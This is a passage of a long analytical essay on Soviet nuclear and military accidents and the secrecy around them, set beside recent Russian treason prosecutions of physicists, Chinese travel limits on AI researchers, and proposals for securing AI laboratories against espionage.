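The operators now had a problem with xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and strongly absorbs neutrons. At high power the reactor destroys xenon about as quickly as it makes it, but after a shutdown the gas builds up for hours. The operators could leave the reactor off for a day or two, or pull out nearly all the control rods to overcome the xenon. The deputy shift supervisor ordered a restart, although the margin had fallen below the permitted minimum.

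Mikhail Karrask, the engineer at the controls, started the reactor on his second attempt, but the reaction took hold in only one small region of the core. When he raised the power, that region overheated. A fuel tube burst, and he pressed the emergency button. The plant later had to remove nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Nobody warned the people living nearby about the release of radioactivity, estimates of which range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

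Most of this comes from memoirs and from comments that Vitaly Abakumov, another engineer on the shift, posted online about forty years later. Abakumov blames Karrask for adjusting the power detectors to get round a safety system. Members of the official inquiry also remembered finding that somebody had done this. Karrask thought that he and his colleagues had prevented a disaster and deserved awards. But the two men agree on the basic sequence, in which staff broke the rules to get a reactor back to full power.

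Abakumov says that managers put the electricity plan first and that the shift did not want to lose its bonus. A former colleague remembered that the operators were afraid of their bosses. This fear was much milder than in 1938, but it was still enough to make five people in a control room take a serious risk. The state afterwards gave the staff and their managers nothing worse than reprimands.

Secrecy limited what anyone could learn from the Leningrad accident, though it did not cause it. The weapons ministry investigated its own plant and refused to show the inquiry's papers to the Ministry of Power. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer who was training at Leningrad, went to the control room the next day and asked to see the shift log, but the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the other ministry. Officially, a manufacturing defect had broken the tube. The day after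 the accident, the government gave final approval for two more RBMKs at Chernobyl.

Engineers inside the weapons ministry understood that the design was at fault. In May 1976 the ministry set up a commission, which recommended checking whether the emergency system could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but the state installed one only after 1986.

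Chernobyl's staff did receive one important result of the inquiry, a rule that operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods, but they did not know the reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. A rule about even power seems safer to bend for a few hours than one about emergency shutdown.

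### Who knew about the rods

In November and December 1983, engineers were starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later. At both reactors, they measured the brief rise in power that falling control rods could cause.

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned that in some conditions an emergency shutdown of an RBMK reactor could increase reactivity, and that closer study would probably uncover other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the control rods and, until then, limiting how many of them operators could raise completely. In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to other organisations and every RBMK plant, saying it planned to allow no more than 150 fully raised rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core.

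Nobody put the limit into the operating instructions. According to the IAEA, many specialists seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The proposed limit would not have been very safe anyway, because it allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

The 1984 letter shows that plant managers had at least some notice of the problem, which makes it hard to accept that designers simply hid a deadly flaw from the plants. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, stresses that the flaws were known and that the upgrades came slowly or not at all. It does not dwell on the plant's failure to act on the results of its own start-up tests.

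But Shteynberg's commission found that, until the accident, RBMK operators did not know that the margin determined whether the emergency system would work. The instructions did not list it among the important reactor parameters. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

The designers may have left the operators uninformed partly because they could not write an honest instruction without admitting that the reactor broke Soviet safety rules. Those rules required an emergency system that stopped the reaction quickly and reliably under all conditions, but this reactor's system did so only when operators kept enough rods in the core. The commission makes a similar point when it explains why the instructions treated the margin as they did, though it has no document in which a designer gives this motive.

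### The night of 26 April 1986

The test at Chernobyl was meant to improve safety. Engineers hoped that if the plant lost its outside electricity supply, a turbine slowing to a stop could power the cooling pumps for a short time. They should have checked this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, but the plant began commercial operation without the test. Attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not settled the question.

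On 25 April the operators reduced the reactor to half power and kept it there for about 11 hours, while xenon built up. Shortly after midnight the power fell almost to nothing, for reasons that are still unclear. To raise it again, the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods. The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts of heat, but they could reach only 200 and decided to go ahead.

At that power level the detectors inside the core were of little use, so an operator had to rely largely on experience. He might need to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. At 01:23:40, as the test was ending, the operator pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising too fast. The next log entry records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before they were fully inserted.

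Two workers died from the Chernobyl explosion and 28 more died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, counts 15 deaths from thyroid cancer since then. Projections of eventual cancer deaths linked to the accident run into the thousands, but they depend on disputed assumptions about small doses of radiation.

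### What Soviet officials told the world

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna an account of the Chernobyl accident that was unusually frank by Soviet standards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, Western analysts read the Soviet report as admitting that the design had contributed, particularly through the positive void effect. But the delegation put most of the blame on the operators and did not mention the rods.

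Reports to the government inquiry had described some of the design faults by early June. Soviet officials had two months to include them in their account of the accident but left them out. Western analysts suspected something was missing when their calculations of the explosion could not make the power rise fast enough. They suggested that the falling rods had made the explosion worse, and Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. That year a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison.

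The IAEA's advisory group had found the Soviet explanation plausible in 1986. In 1992 it corrected several charges against the operators.

| The 1986 account | The 1992 review |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed |
| Operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
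| An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power; it might have destroyed the reactor a little earlier |
| Operators let the margin fall too low | They did, and this was much more dangerous than the first review had understood |

The IAEA still thought that the operators had made some very poor decisions, above all changing the test on the spot, but it gave much more weight to the reactor's design. It called the long failure to correct its control rods "reprehensible". It concluded that the whole Soviet nuclear industry lacked a safety culture, meaning the habit of putting safety first at every level.

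It did not establish for certain what started the final surge. The falling control rods were probably decisive, but slowing pumps might have increased the steam first. Dyatlov objected to the theory that the water was too warm and had started boiling at the bottom of the core. In Nuclear Engineering International, he said he had told the IAEA's director general in 1987 that this theory was wrong. Neither explanation changes the case against the reactor's designers much, since a safe reactor would have survived both slower pumps and an emergency shutdown.

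### Cost, design and the missing inspector

Many of the faults at Chernobyl came from ordinary decisions about money and equipment. The state compared three kinds of reactor for the site and chose the RBMK, which came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, because its parts were easier to get. Its designers wanted to keep fuel in the core for a long time because this was cheaper, but the void effect grew stronger the longer the fuel stayed there.

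The designers of the RBMK reactor economised on emergency rods. A 1965 draft had 68, with absorbers long enough to cover the whole core. The first reactors had 21, with five-metre absorbers in a seven-metre core. The emergency system normally reduced power in a controlled way instead of dropping every rod at once, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt the electricity grid. Soviet computers were too weak for much of the analysis, and good three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the Chernobyl accident.

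An inspector with real independence could have challenged these choices. Under rules from 1974, designers had to list every departure from the safety standards in a new plant and get it approved. Shteynberg's commission found violations of nine articles of those rules in Unit 4, but the designers had listed none, so nobody had to compensate for them.

The state committee for nuclear safety was only three years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Until 1984 it had been a division of the weapons ministry, which was responsible for the reactor's design, so the ministry had been checking its own work. The inspectors could see the designs, so their lack of independence was a bigger problem than secrecy. But secrecy made it harder for anyone else to notice what the inspectors had missed, because physicists outside the ministry and journalists had no way to compare the reactor with the rules.

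Secrecy about earlier accidents may also have made engineers overconfident. A. K. Kalugin, a specialist on the RBMK reactor, wrote in 1990 that years of accident-free work with military reactors had led people to believe that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Yet in July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 had lost its cooling, and eight sailors had died of radiation sickness within weeks. The Kurchatov Institute's leaders knew about the navy's troubles, but an engineer at a civilian power station could easily have believed that military reactors had never had an accident.

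Civilian reactors also had accidents. *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious ones at power reactors before 1986 and says all were kept secret even from the industry's own managers and operators. This is a blog post, a weak source for so exact a number, and "all" goes too far because the staff of a damaged plant knew what had happened there. But the IAEA's review confirms the main complaint in one case, since the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the accident at Leningrad.

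An account of the burst fuel tube might not have changed what the Chernobyl operators did. The Leningrad shift knew about the predecessor of the 15-rod rule and broke it, and the Chernobyl shift broke the 15-rod rule itself for hours. But it's hard to believe that anyone would have raised nearly every rod if he had known that pressing the emergency button could then increase the reactor's power. This was the most valuable warning that the operators never received, and in 1984 neglect kept it from them at least as much as secrecy did.

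### Mayak, Nedelin, Bondarenko and Sverdlovsk

Four earlier accidents in military and space programmes had very different causes, but the state hid each of them for years.

| Accident | Date | Deaths | What officials told the public | Public admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste explosion at the Mayak plutonium plant | 29 September 1957 | None known at once; later cancer deaths uncertain | Nothing about an explosion | 1989 |
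| Missile explosion that killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin | 24 October 1960 | At least 74; some estimates exceed 100 | Nedelin had died in an air crash | 1989 |
| Fire that killed the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko | 23 March 1961 | 1 | Nothing | 1986 |
| Anthrax release at Sverdlovsk | 2 April 1979 | At least 66 | People had eaten infected meat | 1992 |

At Mayak, in the Urals, the cooling failed in an underground tank of highly radioactive waste. The liquid evaporated, and the salts left behind exploded. Beria's atomic project had built the plant in a great hurry, and its tanks were hard to inspect or repair, so haste and bad design explain the explosion better than secrecy does. Secrecy did its harm afterwards, when the authorities moved more than 10,000 people off the contaminated land without telling them why, some of them more than a year after the explosion. Most people abroad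 learned of the disaster only in 1976, from the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev.

Nedelin, who commanded the country's strategic missile forces, also died because of haste. Engineers at the Tyuratam launch site were trying to launch a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, they kept working on the fuelled rocket instead of draining it. Nedelin sat near the pad to hurry them along. A stray electrical command then started the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it.

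The men at the pad knew that the fuel was dangerous, so nobody had kept a vital warning from them. But they could not easily ask for a delay while the most senior officer in their service was sitting beside the rocket. Fear of arrest had little to do with this, and the inquiry punished no one. The missile's designers also learned what had gone wrong and corrected it, even though the government told the public a false story about an aeroplane crash. A programme can still learn from an accident it hides from outsiders, as long as the people who need the facts are cleared to know them.

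Bondarenko was 24 and near the end of a long isolation test in Moscow when he cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool and threw it away. It landed on a hot plate. The fire spread at once in the chamber's oxygen-rich air, and his colleagues could not open the door until they had equalised the pressure. It is doubtful that news of his death could have saved the three American astronauts who died in a fire in the pure oxygen of their Apollo capsule in 1967, though some writers have suggested it. The Americans had already had oxygen fires of their own, including one that killed two navy divers in 1965, and had used pure oxygen anyway.

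The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a military laboratory that was making biological weapons in breach of an international treaty. Spores escaped into the air and drifted over the southern edge of the city. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the weapons programme, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery because nobody had recorded the removal in the official log. If he was right, an ordinary industrial mistake caused the leak.

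Secrecy made the consequences worse. Doctors treated the first patients without knowing that these patients had inhaled anthrax, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores. No outside inspector could have checked the laboratory's filters, because the state publicly denied having such a programme.

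### Safety work that succeeded

Soviet engineers were often good at finding hazards. During tests in 1983, they found the fault in the control rods before it had hurt anyone, and scientists at the Kurchatov Institute quickly recognised the danger. After the Leningrad accident, the designers added more control rods and a better system for regulating local power, and used richer fuel to make the reactor more stable. When a rocket caught fire on the pad at Tyuratam in 1983, its escape system pulled two cosmonauts clear with seconds to spare.

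The repairs after Chernobyl are even stronger evidence that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. The ministries announced the main technical changes within six weeks. They doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, added fixed absorbers to weaken the void effect and stopped operators from raising the rods all the way. Later they replaced the rods and installed a separate shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Engineers had proposed several of these changes years before but could not get anyone with authority to carry them out.

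The danger that the space programme's escape system guarded against was easier to see than the flaw in the reactor's rods. Everyone at a launch could see a rocket explode, and if cosmonauts died after the state had announced their flight, their deaths would be public. A reactor with a dangerous flaw could supply electricity for years while its managers met their targets.

### Secrecy in Western nuclear programmes

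Western governments also hid nuclear accidents, sometimes for longer. On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a British reactor at Windscale caught fire while making plutonium for bombs. The public learned of it quickly, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a shortened account of the inquiry because he feared the full report would put the United States off nuclear cooperation. The full report stayed secret until 1988.

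In December 1949, officials at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. They did not warn people living downwind. The public found out 37 years later, in 1986, when the government gave in to pressure and released 19,000 pages of records. The Soviet government took 32 years to admit the Mayak explosion. The CIA had known about it for years without telling the American public.

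So the length of the silence cannot explain why the Soviet record was worse, if it was. Weapons plants in both countries also largely inspected themselves. An important difference was that the Soviet state extended the habits of its weapons programme to civilian power stations. American companies that ran power reactors answered to a separate regulator, and their opponents could take them to court. British residents at least knew that Windscale had burned, and in 1959 Parliament created an inspectorate for nuclear sites, though it exempted the authority that ran Windscale.

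Openness alone did not ensure that warnings reached the people who needed them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for similar plants, but it went astray within the company. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, and part of the core melted.

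The Davis-Besse warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island, although no secrecy law kept it from them. The case closely resembles that of the Soviet letter about the rods, and it shows that much of what went wrong at Chernobyl could have happened in an open country. After Three Mile Island, though, a presidential commission published its findings within seven months, and the American industry changed its training and began to share reports of faults. Soviet engineers could read those findings too, but the IAEA noted that their own industry had not acted on the lessons by 1986.

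## Scientists under suspicion in Russia and China today

Russia has recently imprisoned several missile researchers for treason, and China has reportedly begun to restrict foreign travel by its leading AI specialists. Journalists can still interview some of those affected, which historians of the Great Terror mostly could not do. But the Russian trials are closed and Chinese officials rarely explain themselves, so these cases provide better evidence about how scientists react than about the charges or the damage to research.

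### The Novosibirsk treason cases

Some of the research behind Russia's hypersonic missiles comes from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics (ITAM) in Novosibirsk. These missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound, which makes them hard to shoot down. Since June 2022 the FSB, the KGB's main successor inside Russia, has arrested three of the institute's leading scientists and two physicists who worked elsewhere in Siberia. Most of the details below come from *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit*, an account by T-invariant, a news site that covers Russian science.

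| Physicist | Arrest | Age at arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov, ITAM | June 2022 | 75 | 14 years, May 2024 |
| Dmitry Kolker, Institute of Laser Physics | June 2022 | 54 | Died within days, before any trial |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, director of ITAM | August 2022 | 55 | 15 years, September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev, ITAM | April 2023 | 79 | 12.5 years, May 2026; has appealed |
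| Vladislav Galkin, Tomsk Polytechnic University | 2023 | 68 | 12.5 years, May 2026; has appealed |

Kolker had advanced pancreatic cancer. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Hypersonic paranoia* (2024), officers took him from his hospital bed and flew him to a Moscow prison, and he died two days later.

T-invariant counts eleven victims of the "hypersonic" cases since 2015. This is slightly too high, because it includes Kolker, whose recent papers were unrelated to hypersonics. The scale is far smaller than that of the Great Terror.

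The public knows very little about the charges. Investigators accused Shiplyuk of sharing classified material at a scientific conference in China in 2017, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia jails hypersonic scientist for 15 years for treason* (2024). The Moscow Times' *Russian Hypersonic Flight Scientist Jailed 15 Years for Treason* (2024) reports that he denied it. The allegations against Zvegintsev and Galkin remain secret. Unnamed sources told the state news agency TASS that the case arose from an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026).

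Supporters say the security services had cleared the men's publications and conference trips in advance, according to The Straits Times' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason*. If they are right, following the clearance procedure was not enough to protect researchers. Clearance would not prove the men innocent, however, since a speaker can reveal more than his approved text.

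Some of the evidence came from other accused scientists. Alexander Kuranov, a physicist in St Petersburg, testified against Maslov as part of a plea bargain and received seven years, although the legal minimum for treason is twelve. Even without beatings, such bargains give accused scientists a strong reason to accuse their colleagues.

The appeal by Zvegintsev and Galkin opened behind closed doors on 29 October 2026. According to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026), the judges ordered a medical examination of Galkin and adjourned the case. His relatives say he has an illness that legally exempts him from serving his sentence. The court had left both men under house arrest after the verdict in May, which the human rights lawyer Ivan Pavlov finds astonishing. He suspects the authorities are starting to doubt whether they are prosecuting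 the right people. But the prosecutions have continued. In July a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher on treason charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

### The open letter and the young scientists

After Zvegintsev's arrest, ITAM's staff published an open letter on the institute's website. They wrote that the state judged their work mainly by how widely they presented it in journals and at conferences, yet "any paper or presentation can lead to high treason charges". They said they did not understand how to continue doing their jobs. The letter later disappeared from the website.

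The staff wanted to help their colleagues, so they had reason to emphasise the harm to science. But defending accused traitors in public was risky, and people seldom take such a risk to express a fear they don't have. The letter is therefore good evidence that they were afraid, but weaker evidence for their other claim, that the cases were putting young academics off the field.

After the arrests of the three ITAM scientists, some young researchers in Novosibirsk met the regional FSB and asked where the limits were. T-invariant reports that the FSB told them, roughly, to work well and not do anything bad.

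If the rules clearly banned publishing certain measurements, scientists could still publish everything else. When nobody will say what is forbidden, a cautious physicist may also give up harmless work or change fields. One ITAM physicist, speaking anonymously, thinks the FSB has little interest in preventing leaks because it meets its targets by arresting scientists. If he is right, vague rules suit the investigators. He says the KGB, by contrast, issued warnings and tried to prevent leaks, which seems a generous view of the KGB.

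A source at the institute knows of three young colleagues who left after the arrests and believes there were more. Shiplyuk's son, who had begun his career there, now works in IT. But the arrests started four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when young professionals had other reasons to leave Russian science. It is hard to tell how much the arrests contributed without knowing how many people normally left in a year and whether nearby institutes lost staff at the same rate.

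Publications are also hard to interpret. Zvegintsev and Shiplyuk kept publishing papers after their arrests, and a 2025 patent lists Zvegintsev as a co-inventor of a grenade-launcher round for shooting down drones. A paper may appear long after its author did the work, and colleagues may add an imprisoned man's name to help his case. A count of papers could therefore fail to show a collapse in research for several years.

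Shiplyuk, the former head of a hypersonics laboratory, now works in the sewing shop of a penal colony in Syktyvkar. His daughter says he cannot get even popular science books there. He has written to various authorities proposing closed research centres like the old prison design bureaus, but T-invariant reports no sign that the state has taken up the idea. In 1939, by contrast, the secret police were searching the camps for engineers they could put back to work.

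On 12 May 2026, a week after Zvegintsev was sentenced, officials told Putin that the Sarmat intercontinental missile, which can carry hypersonic gliders, had passed a test. Even if the test went as well as they claimed, it is weak evidence that the arrests did no harm, because engineers had started developing the missile long before them. The Katyusha, similarly, reached the front after its designer had been executed. Shiplyuk's best-known papers concern basic questions, such as how the thin layer of air next to a surface becomes unstable. Any loss from interrupting that kind of work would show up in later weapons.

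### Chinese limits on travel

There is no sign that China has treated its AI researchers as Russia has treated its hypersonics specialists. China's reported measures restrict travel, and most of the reports rely on unnamed sources.

| Measure | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | 2025 | Newspaper report |
| DeepSeek holding some employees' passports | 2025 | Unnamed sources |
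| Official approval for foreign trips by important AI staff at private firms | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| The same requirement for some spouses and children | Reported September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security | In force from 15 September 2026 | Official rules |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in early 2025 for its R1 model. Reports soon followed that it had taken its employees' passports. A journalist cited three unnamed sources who said the aim was to stop staff disclosing confidential data, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government ordered this, or how many people it affected. Who gave the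 order matters because it is much more ordinary for a company to protect its trade secrets than for a state to control its scientists.

The reports from 2026 do attribute the travel restrictions to the state. In May, Bloomberg's sources said that government agencies had begun to require people in advanced AI work, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for foreign travel. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg.

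*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by September sources were describing a wider requirement that covered the families of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. A family that stays behind gives a traveller a reason to return, so this rule may do more to prevent emigration than to protect documents.

The official rules of 15 September are a separate measure. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes them as sweeping, and Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (2026) explains that they allow exit bans on people who break technology-export rules. The rules confirm that the government is willing to stop people leaving to protect technological security, but not that it keeps a list of AI researchers who need permission.

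Bloomberg warns that the limits could make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. Both of the reporters' predictions are plausible, but the articles do not name anyone who has left.

### Removals in Chinese defence science

China's weapons programmes have lost senior figures more openly. Early in 2026 the legislature removed three deputies who came from the defence industry, according to RMF24's *Trzęsienie ziemi w chińskiej armii. "Lecą" kolejne głowy*. Liu Cangli had long headed the academy that designs nuclear weapons, Luo Qi was chief engineer of the state nuclear corporation, and Zhou Xinmin had run the main maker of military aircraft. The authorities gave no reason, though removal from the legislature often comes before criminal charges.

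In March the Chinese Academy of Engineering deleted the online profiles of nuclear weapons specialist Zhao Xiangeng, radar expert Wu Manqing and missile engineer Wei Yiyin, ABC Color's *Academia china elimina perfiles de tres expertos ligados al armamento estratégico* (2026) reports. It later removed the profile of Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, who had headed the military's main science and technology body, according to ABC Color's *La Academia China de Ingeniería elimina el perfil de un destacado experto* (2026). The academy has not explained any of these deletions, and they do not prove that anyone was arrested.

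Officials have said more about the generals. On 28 August the state news agency Xinhua announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had lost their seats on the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, after investigations into suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Their removal left the commission with two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The army's newspaper had also accused them of undermining the authority of Xi Jinping, the commission's chairman, which analysts read as a charge of disloyalty.

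Outsiders don't know why the scientists were removed, so the evidence about them doesn't establish RMF24's view that Beijing values political control above steady military modernisation. If some of them took bribes from suppliers, replacing them could improve the weapons. Most were senior managers in their sixties or seventies, so their absence would affect budgets and decisions sooner than experiments. Their removal may still make their successors nervous about approving a risky project or reporting a failure, but that would be hard to see from outside.

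### The gap to the leading models

Chinese laboratories have continued to release strong AI models under the travel limits. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treats this as the end of the American lead, but results from one kind of programming are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

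Researchers usually express the gap as the age of the American model that a new Chinese one can match. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, is the latest study to measure the gap in months. It reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This figure covers only cybersecurity, and it compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own servers, so it is an imperfect comparison of the two countries.

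Two other measurements nearly agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities, although they report different gaps. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put the model about 8 months behind the leading models in April 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British government's AI Security Institute, which found the same model and an earlier GLM only 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity. CAISI considered DeepSeek close to GPT-5, from August 2025, while the British tests placed it between GPT-5 and a Claude model from that November. Using one of these models instead of the other as the reference changes the gap by three months.

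They disagree more about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. The British institute found that the gap had narrowed from its 2025 range of 6–10 months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for the best American model. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the earlier gaps as 9 percent in May and 15 percent at the start of the year. Such percentages tend to shrink as both sides approach a perfect score, even if the weaker side is still just as many months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

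### Why the gap cannot measure the cost

The travel limits could have slowed China's progress even though the LiveBench gap shrank in the same months that the limits reportedly spread. Suppose better chips and cleverer training would have cut China's lag from eight months to five, and the travel limits added one month. The measured lag would still have fallen, from eight months to six.

The lag could just as easily grow for reasons unrelated to travel. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and American companies are trying to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The lag also depends on when American companies release their models. An extra month of lag would be hard to detect anyway, because the British estimate alone spans three months.

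The travel limits are also too recent to have affected current models much. The team behind Kimi K3 must have done much of its work before Bloomberg's first report in May, and it could read foreign papers without leaving Beijing. Travel adds informal conversation, job offers and collaboration, which would influence later projects. Chinese companies still publish many of their models for anyone to download, so their researchers are much less isolated than Soviet weapons engineers were.

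A better test would compare researchers who need permission to travel with similar researchers who do not, looking at their papers, foreign co-authors and job moves. But officials have not published the list of people who need permission, and they choose people for their importance, so the two groups would have differed from the start. The comparison would also miss students who take jobs abroad to avoid ever being listed, and the discoveries they might have made in China.

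## Whether the Soviet record applies to a state AI programme

In late 2026 private companies were still building the most advanced American AI systems, and the United States government had not taken over any of these companies. But security specialists have described in some detail how a state could protect this work. Their plans include measures that the Soviet Union also used, such as state vetting, strict limits on sharing information between teams, and limits on travel. They do not include arresting people for failed tests or banning theories, so the Soviet record applies only where the milder controls did harm by themselves.

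### What tight control would involve

A state that wanted to keep its best AI from rivals would have to guard its models' weights and its researchers' ideas. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of how to protect weights. The study covers 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study.

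Ideas are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a researcher can reveal some of them in a short conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extend RAND's five levels to ideas. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole those methods could save years of work.

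| Level | How the organisation divides up its research | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Informal need-to-know | Very little |
| 3 | Formal compartments, enforced by computer systems | Similar to a careful defence contractor |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | A fundamentally different way of working |
| 5 | Complete isolation, with nobody working in two top compartments | As at level 4, with no remote work, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site |

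Limits on publication would change the least, since the leading American companies had already stopped publishing their main advances by 2024.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the top security levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Most of the 20 workshop participants worked in security, and only one was listed as a specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so they were better placed to judge what would stop a spy than how much research would suffer. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* goes further, claiming that security good enough to stop a state would slow safety research a lot, as well as capability work.

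Some engineers hope to reduce the harm that strict security does to research. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, a leader of the SL5 Task Force describes a group of about 40 people who want American laboratories to have the option of security level 5 (SL5) within three years. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for rules that protect productivity as well as secrets. IFP, an American policy institute, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards the same level. Nobody will know how well such designs work until a laboratory tries to do research under them.

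### How far governments have gone

On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force coordinates federal policy and does no AI research. Clayton has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. His group will also review the government's system for reporting breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That week the leading companies had signed a commitment to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

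AI companies face some pressure to control their staff more closely. In early October the police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, who had allegedly hidden a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* also reports that in January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. The chair of Humans First, an American advocacy group, wants more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. These cases are a good argument for watching what insiders do with secrets, but a weaker one for judging people by nationality. The KGB also judged people by their backgrounds, because it could not tell what they believed.

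China's reported requirement that some AI researchers get permission to travel abroad goes further than anything the United States has announced. American opinion on state control of AI is divided. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it, while Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for a takeover. A commission that advises Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, warns that setting up and securing one would not be easy.

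### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for strict security in June 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the most important AI secrets deserve the same protection as designs for bombers and submarines. He wants researchers to work in secure government-style rooms, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He thinks only a government could provide all this, because only a government can vet people so thoroughly and threaten to imprison them for leaks.

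Aschenbrenner expects the secrets to be defensible because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms keep their secrets, even though staff at some of them told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms do not have to stop a foreign state willing to spend billions of dollars on espionage.

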